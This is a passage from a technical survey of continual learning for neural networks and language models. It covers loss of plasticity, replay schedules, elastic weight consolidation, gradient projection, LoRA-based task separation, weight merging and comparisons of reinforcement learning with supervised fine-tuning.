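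T is the number of 5-billion-token turns before learning starts to slow, and P is the number of weights. A model ten times larger can therefore train only about 6.7 times as long before it slows. For a model with a billion weights, the formula puts this point at 1.8 trillion tokens, or 1,800 per weight. If the formula holds, small models trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight are well past the point where learning starts to slow. But the formula is based on only eight small models, and two of them fit it poorly.

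Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of language were not necessary for the loss. The 27-million-weight model lost plasticity more slowly on the mixture. It took 475 billion tokens to become worse at Vietnamese than at its first test, compared with 320 billion when it trained on the languages in turn.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not find a single internal cause for the loss of learning ability. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units in one layer went dormant. In the 12-million-weight model, learning kept getting worse after the fifth cycle, although dormancy did not increase. In the 106-million-weight model, the average weight size shrank for twelve cycles after learning began to decline.

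The evidence for larger models is less direct. The formula roughly matches the results of Springer and colleagues. Their model, which had a billion weights, became harder to fine-tune after about 2.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. Much of that damage was forgetting, but the model also scored up to 3% lower on instruction-following, the skill that the fine-tuning taught. When they fine-tuned it to answer questions about images, the new skill did not suffer.

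Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, found a narrower kind of loss when they trained a language model on about 100 million tokens from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The longer the model trained on this text, the more slowly it later learned to solve mathematics problems, write programs and answer general questions. Its ability to learn more PubMed text did not decline.

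They traced part of the problem to the output embeddings, the same matrix that accounted for much of the forgetting in the Korean experiments. During training, the error signal passes back through this matrix before it reaches the rest of the network. PubMed training changed the matrix in a way that weakened the signals from unrelated tasks. Restoring the original matrix recovered some of the lost learning speed. This is good evidence that the matrix matters, though restoring it may also have brought back forgotten general knowledge, which would make the new tasks easier.

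Choices made in pretraining also affect plasticity. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned each on a range of tasks. Weight decay above the usual 0.1 gave better results after fine-tuning. For a billion-weight model trained on 140 tokens per weight, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss but 0.3 gave the best fine-tuned model, so a developer who chose by pretraining loss alone would pick the one that learns less well later. However, each test involved only one round of fine-tuning.

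### Long reinforcement learning runs and robots

Heavy supervised fine-tuning can leave a language model unresponsive to the reinforcement learning that often follows. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports that such models put too much probability on a few tokens. Blending their weights with the original model's, then returning selected units to their original values, made the models respond better to reinforcement learning.

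Long reinforcement learning runs can also stall through entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Some popular algorithms sample several answers to each question and learn from the differences in their scores. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains that once the answers become too alike, little is left to learn from. In a run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and learning stopped. Further steps only narrowed the model's answers. The network might still learn well from more varied examples, even though the stall looks like loss of plasticity from outside.

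In robots, loss of plasticity may be connected to the amount of random variation in a policy's actions. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) make this link for PPO in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They ran benchmark tests and also deployed a policy on a real seven-jointed arm.

Making a network larger does not reliably protect its ability to learn. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found more dormant units and collapsing gradients in larger fully connected networks, while large networks with many connections removed mostly avoided both. Pretrained robot models may do better, since *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that vision-language-action models can learn tasks one after another by reinforcement learning while losing little plasticity.

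None of these studies followed a vision-language-action model, or a language model with hundreds of billions of weights, through hundreds of successive updates. This case matters most for a system meant to learn for years after release. It is also unclear which remedy would suit such a model. *FIRE* (2026) found that fully resetting a language model before further pretraining worked poorly because it erased too much. Shrink-and-perturb helped, and a more controlled reset helped more.

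### When protecting old skills makes new learning harder

A method that only prevents forgetting can make loss of plasticity worse. With replay, the average gradient is λ·g_new + (1 − λ)·g_old, where λ is the new task's share of the training examples. Storing more old examples makes λ smaller, so the old tasks have more influence on the weight updates. In Cho and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, larger stores raised overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on new tasks.

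The smaller share of new examples is only part of the reason. The researchers also compared continued training with training from scratch on the same mixture of new and stored images. Continuing was better with 4% of the old images (48.6% against 46.2%), but starting from scratch was better with 80% (78.9% against 75.7%). Both networks had the same data, so the weights left over from earlier tasks had become a handicap.

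Penalties on changing important weights can cause similar trouble. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) tested how well networks learned upcoming tasks from a few examples. Elastic weight consolidation, one such penalty, did well on a short sequence of tasks but got markedly worse on longer ones, while plain training and replay improved slightly.

Restoring plasticity can increase forgetting. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), a penalty that kept the weight matrices well-conditioned improved new learning but increased forgetting by about 10%.

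Some methods therefore address both forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn. Cho and colleagues moved the less active weights halfway back to their values before the current task, then averaged the weights over the rest of training. With 80% of old images stored, this raised accuracy from 75.7% to 77.7%, though the partial reset without averaging was no better than plain replay. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Elsayed and Mahmood, 2024) describes a method that adds random changes during training and makes them smaller for useful units. In long reinforcement learning runs with PPO, this method avoided the decline in performance that occurred with Adam after early learning.

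## Training again on old data (replay)

Replay mixes old examples, or new ones made to resemble them, into later training. If an old skill gets worse, the loss on those examples rises, and training adjusts the weights to restore the skill. In the two-weight network, minimising both squared errors together eventually brings the weights to (0,2), even if replay makes up only a small share of the training.

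### The basic algorithm

A typical version has four steps:

1. Set up a buffer with room for M examples, and choose p, the share of each batch that will come from it.
2. As each new example arrives, decide whether to store it. Under a common rule called reservoir sampling, everything enters until the buffer is full. After that, the n-th example enters with probability M/n and replaces a stored example picked at random. Every example seen so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer.
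3. Fill a fraction p of each batch with random draws from the buffer and the rest with new examples.
4. Take one gradient step on the whole batch, then repeat from step 2.

The size of the buffer and the share of replay in training are separate choices. A bigger buffer needs more storage, while a bigger share needs more computing time. If the model must still see all the new data, a replay share of p multiplies the number of training steps by 1/(1 − p), which is 1.33 for 25% replay and 2 for 50%.

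In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) kept all the old text on disk and varied only its share of the training data. They trained models with 99 million to 6 billion weights on English, French and German in turn, using 100 billion tokens of each. Replaying 25% old text was a better use of computing power than making the model larger. Going from 25% to 50% reduced forgetting further, but using the extra computing power for a larger model would have helped more.

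*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) presents dark experience replay, which also stores the network's logits in the buffer. These are the raw scores the network gave each category earlier in training, and later training penalises any difference between them and the current scores. For a photograph labelled as a cat, the logits also record how highly the network scored it as a dog, so each stored example constrains the network more than a label alone would. The method needs no boundaries between tasks, and it outperformed established methods on standard tests and on a stream of digits designed to have no clear boundaries. One drawback is that the stored scores preserve any mistakes the network was making at the time.

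### How much old text a language model needs

Fine-tuning on a small specialist collection seems to need very little old text. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, ran 1,500 fine-tunings on 12 kinds of text, with models of 41 million to 1.27 billion weights and between 300,000 and 30 million new tokens. They measured forgetting by the loss on general web text and fitted this formula:

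loss after = loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of distinct new tokens, and the other letters except p are constants fitted to each kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with model size. B is always large, so a tiny share of old text has the same effect in the formula as a much larger model. For mathematics problems B is 9,135, and 1% replay cuts the middle term by a factor of about 28. For Wikipedia, which is closer to the pretraining text, the factor is only about 2. Bethune and colleagues suggest 1% as a rule of thumb. (E, about 0.05, remains however much old text is mixed in. They attribute it to a fine-tuning learning rate higher than the one at the end of pretraining.)

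In one of their runs with 1% replay, the model had seen only about 600,000 old tokens by the time it did best on the new text. But the pool of old text can be too small. When they limited it to as little as 32,000 tokens and fine-tuned on a large new collection, the model saw the same passages many times, began to memorise them, and forgot more of everything else.

Larger updates have used far more replay. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, continued pretraining on hundreds of billions of new tokens, using 5% replay when the new text was English, like the old, and 25% when it was German. They also report that DeepSeek used 30% when it trained its DeepSeek-V2 model on a further 6 trillion tokens. The share of replay needed probably grows with the amount of new text and how much it differs from the old,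 though these runs differ in other ways too.

Replay can even improve the new skill when new examples are scarce. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models of 150 million weights on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Mixing in the best share of general web text improved performance on the new material as much as having up to 1.87 times as much of that material would have. In Llama 3.1 8B, replay raised success at navigating websites by 4.5% and accuracy on Basque questions by 2%. This may be partly because a model trained only on a small dataset soon overfits it. The benefit disappeared when pretraining had already included much of the new material.

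### When to replay, and what

Most methods replay old data at a constant rate, even though the rate of forgetting changes during training. In *FOREVER*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the loss on old tasks while a model learned new ones and found that it rose about seven times faster in the first 60 steps than in steps 240 to 300. Their method therefore replays often at first and less often later, at intervals of 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 "days", which come from research on human memory.

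The method defines a day as the distance the model's weights move during a task's first 24 steps, added up over each step. Each time the running total of this distance reaches the next interval, the model makes two passes through the buffer. During these passes, a penalty pulls the weights towards their values at the end of the previous task, and the pull is stronger when the weights have been changing quickly.

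The main tests used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, and a buffer holding about 20 of each task's 1,000 training examples (2%). The table gives the final average, with backward transfer in brackets. VBM, the closest competitor, also spaces out its replay but counts training steps instead of weight changes.

| Method | 5 classification tasks | Longer sequence of 15 tasks | 15 text-generation tasks |
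|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 47.2 (−12.6) | 36.0 (−17.5) | 8.2 (−27.4) |
| Replay mixed into every step | 65.8 (−8.0) | 65.1 (−11.4) | 34.6 (−14.1) |
| VBM | 71.5 (−5.2) | 68.1 (−6.1) | 41.3 (−3.7) |
| FOREVER | 72.9 (−4.7) | 69.4 (−5.0) | 42.1 (−2.9) |
| Joint training | 77.4 | 77.8 | 48.2 |

The method also beat VBM on models of up to 13 billion weights. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the final average on the text-generation tasks from 49.0 to 50.6.

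Timing accounts for only part of FOREVER's performance. In one ordering of the text-generation tasks, it scored 42.5. Timing replay by training steps instead of weight changes lowered the score to 41.3, while removing the pull towards the old weights lowered it to 39.9. Storing 50% of the old examples instead of 2% raised it to 46.4, but doubling the passes through the small buffer added only 0.1. Where storage is cheap, keeping more examples is the simpler improvement. On a sequence of 30 tasks, FOREVER's final average was only 27.9, with backward transfer of −10.8, though it still beat its competitors.

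Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the distance the weights move is only an indirect sign of forgetting. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure the loss on old text directly. They score each old passage by how much its loss has risen since pretraining, and each new passage by how much higher its loss is than in a separate model already trained on the new text. At every step, the method scores twice as many passages as it needs, half of them old, and trains on the top-scoring half. Old passages made up almost none of the batches at first, because the model hadn't forgotten anything yet, but 19% to 32% by the end of training. The method replayed more of the kinds of text that the model was forgetting most.

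On legal text, a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way learned as much as one trained with a fixed 10% of replay, and its loss on general text rose by 0.071, compared with 0.125 for the fixed-replay model. The method requires an extra scoring pass at every step and the separate model, though a smaller model can be used for this. Each result comes from a single run.

### When the original data is unavailable

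Developers who fine-tune someone else's model often can't replay its pretraining text, because few companies publish it. For Qwen3.5, Thede and colleagues substituted the pretraining text of another model family, Nemotron. Training the 9-billion-parameter version on German lowered its accuracy on reasoning and mathematics by about 10 points without replay and about 6 points with their adaptive replay method. Replaying a fixed share of the substitute text preserved more accuracy, even though the adaptive method had kept the loss on that text low. They point out that a model can lower its loss on a substitute by learning the substitute, without keeping its earlier knowledge.

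Marek and colleagues largely avoided this problem by changing the replay loss:

total loss = loss on new data + c × KL(original model, current model)

The KL divergence compares the two models' predictions for the next token of each replayed passage, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is smallest when the predictions haven't changed, whatever the text. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. For replay, they substituted the published pretraining text of OLMo 3. Ordinary next-token training on this text made forgetting worse than no replay at all, but the KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated forgetting.

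A language model can also write its own replay text. In a small demonstration, a model of 2 million weights learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and addition modulo 1,000 in turn. Before each new task, the researchers froze a copy of the model and had it generate examples of the earlier tasks. The model kept all four skills, whereas without replay it lost the earlier ones. They then fine-tuned a model of 205 million weights on mathematical web pages. With the KL penalty, self-generated text was about as effective as the real pretraining text at preventing forgetting. Next-token training on replay text did slightly worse.

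Chat models are harder to sample from because their later training usually teaches them to write answers, not users' questions. Marek and colleagues gave Llama only the marker that opens a document, and it produced passages resembling pretraining text, including the start of a medical trial report and some Python code. In the Verilog test, this text worked as well as the OLMo text under the KL penalty. But the tests of old skills covered only science and general knowledge. Text resembling web pages might do less to protect a chat model's conversational style or refusals, which come from later training.

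In Marek and colleagues' tests on models with 6 million weights, replay also allowed a higher learning rate with little forgetting, but it could not make up for a lack of spare capacity.

Most of these experiments used models with no more than 46 million weights and added a single new task, so they don't show what happens over many rounds. Generated text can contain the model's errors, and replaying it would reinforce those errors. The model also can't generate what it has already lost, and random samples may miss rare knowledge. If each round's replay comes from the previous round's model, these losses could add up.

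### Replay compared with full retraining

The alternative to updating a model is to start again from random weights and train on all the data. Ibrahim and colleagues found that replay could match the results of full retraining with a fraction of the compute, if they also raised the learning rate at the start of the new training and then lowered it again. On average, their updated model with 405 million weights performed about as well as retrained models, both for new English text and for German. A 10-billion-weight model did the same for English.

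These tests had only one or two updates. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) updated a 3-billion-weight model month by month on web pages collected between May 2013 and July 2024, 114 months in all. With a fixed share of replay and a gradually falling learning rate, the model nearly matched a series of seven models retrained from scratch about every two years. The seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion training tokens in total, about 2.6 times the updated model's 440 billion.

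The match was for web pages in general, and the effect of replay varied by subject. Replay helped with mathematics questions and the documentation for NumPy, a fairly stable programming library. It made results worse on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, and on the documentation for PyTorch, a library that changes quickly. Forgetting old instructions may be useful if they no longer work.

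Joint training on all the data at once doesn't always give the best results. Abbes and colleagues combined 50% replay with a step that regularly moved the weights part of the way back towards earlier values. After learning the three languages in turn, their 6-billion-weight model averaged 77.1 on three general tests, compared with 72.6 for joint training. They call the result unexpected and suggest that the order of the material may have helped.

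### Storage, growth and deletion

Replay gets harder to schedule as the history of old data grows. One of Li and colleagues' schedules gave every month seen so far an equal share of training. By the 114th month, this left less than 1% for new text, and the model learned recent material poorly. Another schedule always gave half of the training to the new month. This keeps the computation per update constant, but by the end each earlier month receives only about 0.4% of the training. Giving every old task a fixed amount of training would avoid both problems, but the computation per update would then grow with the number of tasks.

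A buffer also protects only the skills its examples cover. If a skill is missing from them, Thede and colleagues' method can neither detect its decline nor schedule more training on it. Developers therefore have to identify in advance which skills they want to keep, which is difficult for a general-purpose model.

Stored data may also be private, such as video of someone's home in a household robot's buffer or conversations in a chatbot's. Li and colleagues note that replay becomes more expensive if old data expires and has to be removed, though they leave this out of their calculations. Removing an example from the buffer doesn't remove its effect on the model's weights. Self-generated replay avoids storing the original data, but a language model can reproduce memorised passages, and training on them again could preserve what someone asked the developer to delete.

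## Limiting which weights can change

Replay needs old data or a good substitute. A developer can also protect old skills by limiting how new training changes the weights, usually without keeping any old examples. The limit can be a penalty on changing important weights, a rule about which directions the weights may move in, or a separate set of weights for each task.

### Elastic weight consolidation

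The best-known penalty is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived from Bayes' rule. Suppose a network has learned task A and now trains on task B. If the two datasets are independent given the weights, then

log p(θ | A and B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

The term log p(B | θ) is the loss on B with its sign reversed, and log p(B) doesn't depend on the weights. Everything the old data imply about the weights is therefore in p(θ | A). No one can calculate this exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on θ*, the weights at the end of training on A. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a quadratic, so finding the most probable weights means minimising

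L_B(θ) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ F (θ − θ*)

F is the Fisher information matrix, which near a minimum matches the Hessian of the old loss. The added term is then the same as ½ ΔᵀHΔ, the second-order estimate of forgetting. For a model with a billion weights, F would have a billion billion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight, and adds a constant λ that sets how much the old task counts:

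L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) × the sum over i of F(i) × (θ(i) − θ*(i))²

F(i) is the average, over A's examples, of the squared derivative of log p(y | x) with respect to weight i. The effect is like tying each weight to its old value with a spring, with stiffer springs for weights that strongly affect A's answers.

The diagonal leaves out how changes in different weights can offset one another. In the two-weight network, every entry of F for task A is 1. Its diagonal gives the penalty (w1 − 1)² + (w2 − 1)². B's loss is proportional to w1², and if loss and penalty count equally, training settles at (0.5, 1). The network then predicts 1.5 for A instead of 2, and 0.5 for B instead of 0, so it solves neither task. Changing λ only moves the result along the line between (1, 1) and (0, 1). The full matrix gives the penalty ((w1 − 1) + (w2 − 1))², which is zero whenever one weight rises as much as the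 other falls, so training can reach (0, 2) and solve both tasks.

In diffusion models, a type of image generator, *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces the diagonal with a matrix built from a single direction, which would be enough in the two-weight case.

### Early results and weak points

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits with shuffled pixels. A penalty that treated all weights equally left the network too little freedom to learn the next task, but with EWC it learned new tasks with only a modest rise in errors on old ones. They then trained one network on ten Atari games, returning to each several times. They counted human-level play as 1 point per game. The network's total stayed below 1 without EWC. It learned several games when EWC was added, though it still did worse than ten separate networks.

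They also found that the diagonal estimate understated the importance of some weights. Random changes to weights it marked as irrelevant lowered the game score.

Another early comparison, by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, was less favourable. On the 20 rotated-digit tasks, EWC scored on average only 2 percentage points higher than plain training after one pass through the data, although the gap grew to 18 points after five. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found that EWC clearly reduced forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

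Part of the trouble is that many programs estimate F from the recorded correct answers, so an example counts in proportion to the square of its loss gradient. In the two-weight network, A's error is zero after training, so F would be zero and EWC would protect nothing. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) identifies this problem in image classifiers, and *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) extends the analysis to other kinds of loss. An example that the model answers correctly with 99% confidence counts about a hundredth as much as one it answers correctly with 90% confidence. Later training can still make the model forget the example it answered with 99% confidence.

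The usual estimate also gives mislabelled examples far too much influence. When Wiest flipped 5% of the labels in a small test, those examples accounted for 78% of the total importance. Dividing each example's contribution by the squared size of its output gradient cut the mislabelled examples' share to 5%. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of everyday objects, this correction raised final accuracy by 2 percentage points over ordinary EWC.

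EWC adds a new penalty after every task, so over a long sequence the weights become harder and harder to change. *NORACL* (2026) derives the effect on a simple network of fixed size, where the share of each new task that the network can store falls as a power law in the number of tasks.

### Restricting the direction of each step

Gradient episodic memory (GEM), Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, stores examples as replay does but uses them to check each update. For every old task k, it calculates the gradient g_k of the loss on the stored examples and requires g · g_k ≥ 0. To first order, the step then raises none of the old losses. If the new gradient g breaks this rule, GEM replaces it with the nearest vector that satisfies it for all the old tasks. With one old task, the replacement is

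g̃ = g − [(g · g_old) / (g_old · g_old)] × g_old

When there are several old tasks, GEM solves a small optimisation problem with one variable per old task. The losses on old tasks can still fall, so learning a new task can improve performance on earlier ones. On the rotated digits, GEM averaged 86% accuracy after one pass, with backward transfer of +5 points. This was slightly better than training on all the tasks shuffled together. GEM's main drawback is that it needs the gradients of all the old tasks at every step.

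Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, store gradients instead of examples. After each task, their method takes 200 training examples and calculates the gradient of the network's score for the correct category. It converts these gradients into a set S of mutually perpendicular vectors, then removes from every new gradient the part that lies along any of them:

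g̃ = g − the sum over v in S of [(g · v) / (v · v)] × v

These are gradients of the output, not the loss, so they don't vanish when the network has learned an example well. In the two-weight network, A's output gradient is (1,1) even when its error is zero. Projecting B's starting gradient, (1,0), gives (0.5, −0.5). Each step therefore lowers w1 and raises w2 by the same amount, until the network reaches (0,2).

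On five shuffled-digit tasks, orthogonal gradient descent averaged 88.4% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for EWC, 79.6% for plain training and 91.1% for joint training. The guarantee is exact only if the outputs are linear in the weights, as they are in the two-weight network. In a deep network, the stored gradients go out of date as the weights change. Farajtabar and colleagues found that high learning rates made the method worse.

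Storage is a bigger obstacle for language models. Each stored gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so 200 gradients for a model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes per number, would take 2.8 terabytes per task. *FOGO* (2026) calls the storage and the projection prohibitive at that scale, and compresses gradients with random projections.

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) works layer by layer. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, so a change ΔW has no effect on the layer's output for x if ΔW·x = 0. The method stores the main directions of each layer's inputs on old tasks and keeps later changes perpendicular to them. This leaves few directions for learning new tasks with similar inputs. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) notes that this approach, called orthogonal projection, works poorly or fails when the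 inputs of different tasks overlap substantially. Such overlap is probably common in language models, since very different tasks share most of their vocabulary and grammar.

### Separate weights for each task

If each task has its own weights, later training can't damage them. Progressive networks, which Andrei Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016, add a new column of layers for every task and freeze the earlier columns. The new column also receives the old columns' internal features, so it can build on them. The drawback is that the network grows with every task.

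PackNet, by Arun Mallya and Svetlana Lazebnik (2018), fits several tasks into one network. After training on a task, it removes the least useful weights, retrains the rest briefly and freezes them. The next task can then use the removed weights, and a stored mask records which weights each task may use. The free weights eventually run out. If every task keeps half of those remaining, only a sixteenth are free after four tasks. SupSup, which Chen and colleagues describe in their survey, leaves all the weights unchanged and finds a different mask for each task.

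Separating tasks this way takes less storage in language models, because a LoRA module is small compared with the model. A developer can train one module per task and keep the original weights frozen, so the model forgets nothing when the right module is loaded. However, a module trained alone gains nothing from the others, and the model can't easily combine skills from several modules in one answer.

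Sharing one LoRA across all tasks gives up this protection, because each new task overwrites the same small matrices. *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (2026) uses this sequential LoRA as the lower bound in its comparisons. Orthogonal LoRA is a compromise that penalizes overlap between the directions of the new update and those of earlier updates.

Confining updates to a LoRA can be combined with other protections. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) applied EWC to LoRA updates. On a sequence of language tasks with T5-large, an older text model, this combination averaged 76.4%, compared with 75.0% for orthogonal LoRA.

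### Choosing weights without a task label

A user rarely tells a chatbot which module to load, so a system with separate modules needs a way to choose. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had this problem with their Atari player, which had a few weights specific to each game. Their program kept a simple statistical model of each game's screen images and picked the game whose model best fit the current screen. When no model fit, it started a new one. Telling the program which game it was playing improved the scores only modestly, but Atari games look very different from one another, which makes them easier to tell apart.

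In language models, the choice of modules usually depends on the input text. LoRAMoE, described in *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026), has a set of LoRA modules and a small trained gate that selects a few of them for each token. The gate needs no task label, but training on new tasks changes it too. The system could then send old questions to the wrong modules, even if the modules themselves are intact.

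Sparse memory fine-tuning selects which weights can change much more finely. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) used a model with 1.3 billion weights in which a memory layer replaces one ordinary layer. The memory layer has a million slots, each with a key and a value. For every token, four lookups each find the 32 keys that best match the model's internal state, and the layer combines the values paired with those keys.

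Training all the slots that a batch of text uses still causes forgetting, because some of them help with grammar or general knowledge. Lin and colleagues therefore score each slot with a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words:

score = (slot's share of lookups in this batch) × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

N is the number of background batches, here 1,000 batches of general web text, and n is how many of them used the slot. A slot's score is zero if every background batch used it, and its share multiplied by 6.9 if none did. Training changes only the values in the 500 highest-scoring slots.

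Researchers taught a model 1,000 trivia facts in turn, using a batch of paraphrases for each, then tested it on Natural Questions, a different set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning. With sparse memory fine-tuning, the model learned at least as many of the new facts as with the other two methods.

Sparse memory used plain gradient descent, while LoRA and full fine-tuning used a version of Adam. This difference doesn't explain why sparse memory forgot less, because it also forgot less when all three methods used Adam. With plain gradient descent, LoRA and full fine-tuning forgot less than they did with Adam but learned fewer facts.

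Lin and colleagues acknowledge that looking facts up in a document store is currently the natural solution for this sort of task. They ultimately want models to learn skills such as coding from experience, but they haven't tested this. Their original method also needs a model pretrained with a memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing pretrained models. It again reports that models learned quickly and forgot little, while fully fine-tuned models learned little and became much worse at mathematical reasoning.

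### Merging old and new weights

Another way to avoid choosing between modules is to combine them after training. The simplest merge is a weighted average:

θ_merged = (1 − α) θ_old + α θ_new

Merging takes almost no computation and needs no old data, but it assumes that the weights between two good solutions are also good. In the two-weight network, averaging (1,1) and (0,1) gives (0.5, 1), the same failed compromise as diagonal EWC. Merging works better if training on the new task starts from the old weights and doesn't move them far. Abbes and colleagues' method combines replay with this kind of averaging, regularly moving the weights part of the way back.

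*Merge before Forget* (2025) merges each newly trained LoRA into a single stored one, so storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks. With Llama-2-7B-chat, the method outperformed the other methods that use no old data on three benchmarks. The paper favours starting each new task from the most recently fine-tuned weights rather than the merged ones, because later merges can then readjust how much each earlier task counts.

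*Continual Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models via Program Memory* (2026) combines merging with routing. Its method builds a LoRA from several parts according to the input, then gradually merges these combinations into one stored LoRA.

### Comparisons with simple baselines on language models

Many of these methods looked good on digit datasets, but the important comparison is with plain fine-tuning and replay on newer models. Wang, Zhang and Zheng (2025) made this comparison in *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models*. They used TRACE, a sequence of tasks that includes financial text, Chinese, science questions, arithmetic and code. The table gives each method's final average score, averaged here over their three task orders.

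| Method | Gemma 2, 2B | Llama 3, 8B | Qwen3, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain full fine-tuning | 12.8 | 29.7 | 44.9 |
| EWC | 14.6 | 34.7 | 45.0 |
| GEM | 14.4 | 36.8 | 42.8 |
| Replay throughout training | 29.0 | 42.6 | 49.3 |
| One LoRA trained in sequence | 33.9 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| Orthogonal LoRA | 36.7 | 41.5 | 38.1 |
| Most relevant 0.1% of weights | 43.1 | 46.5 | 50.9 |

EWC and GEM helped somewhat on Llama 3 but hardly at all on Qwen3, and replay beat both on every model. Orthogonal LoRA was only slightly better than ordinary sequential LoRA on the two smaller models and no better on the largest. Plain fine-tuning did very little damage to Qwen3, possibly because that model had one pass through each task while the others had five.

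The last row is Wang and colleagues' own method. EWC protects weights that mattered for old tasks, but this method selects weights that matter for the new one and freezes the other 99.9%. Its better version scores each weight by

score = |average gradient| / √(average squared gradient + a small constant)

The score is high when most of the new examples push the weight in the same direction. The method needs no old data and has the best average in each column. However, its inventors chose the comparison and report one run for each task order.

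Methods that did well on the sequence could still damage the model's original skills. After full fine-tuning or replay, Llama 3 solved at most 1% of the problems in a programming test. With EWC it solved at most 2.4%, with sequential LoRA 27% to 30%, and with the 0.1% method 32% to 35%. Replay and EWC protected only the tasks in the sequence because neither had any of the original training data.

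EWC can also do worse than no protection. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA on seven TRACE tasks. EWC averaged 22.7, compared with 36.5 for plain sequential training and 33.4 for replay. They attribute this to poor Fisher estimates. But EWC scored zero on the last task, and no later training could have caused the model to forget it, so the model must have failed to learn that task or to answer in the right form. In Wiest's TRACE test with Qwen2.5 3B, EWC scored 59.7, compared with 57.6 for plain training. Correcting EWC's weighting of examples made no clear difference in that test, although it had improved results on images.

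Tuning might explain some of the disagreement. *CaLLM* (2026) tried several learning rates and training lengths for EWC and replay on TRACE, and the ranking of methods didn't change on any task. But that search didn't vary λ, the strength of EWC's penalty, which is the setting most likely to determine whether EWC blocks new learning or fails to protect old skills.

LoRA's advantage depends on the model too. In Wang and colleagues' tests on questions about images, sequential LoRA averaged 68.0 with LLaVA-1.5 7B, compared with 60.4 for replay. With Qwen3-VL 4B, it averaged 35.9, the lowest score of any method, compared with 62.0 for replay. Developers therefore need to test LoRA against replay and plain fine-tuning on their own model, using the skills that matter.

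## Training on the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning may protect old skills without replay, penalties or separate weights. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that models forget less when trained on their own answers than when trained on answers from other sources. Later studies dispute how large the difference is and what causes it.

For a question x, supervised fine-tuning takes an answer y from a fixed dataset and lowers

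−log π(y | x)

where π is the model's policy. This makes y more probable, however unlikely the model was to give it before. Reinforcement learning samples y from the model itself and lowers

−A(x, y) × log π(y | x)

The advantage, A, is positive for answers that scored better than expected and negative for those that scored worse. Most of the studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which sets A by comparing each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question.

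### Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning

*RL's Razor* compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with 3 billion weights, which learned mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. A fourth test used OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that learned to pick up a can in a simulator. The researchers measured forgetting on six general benchmarks for the language model and on opening and closing drawers for the robot. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping old skills. With reinforcement learning, old skills stayed almost unchanged as the new one improved. With supervised fine-tuning, gains on the new task came with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics this happened even when the gains were small.

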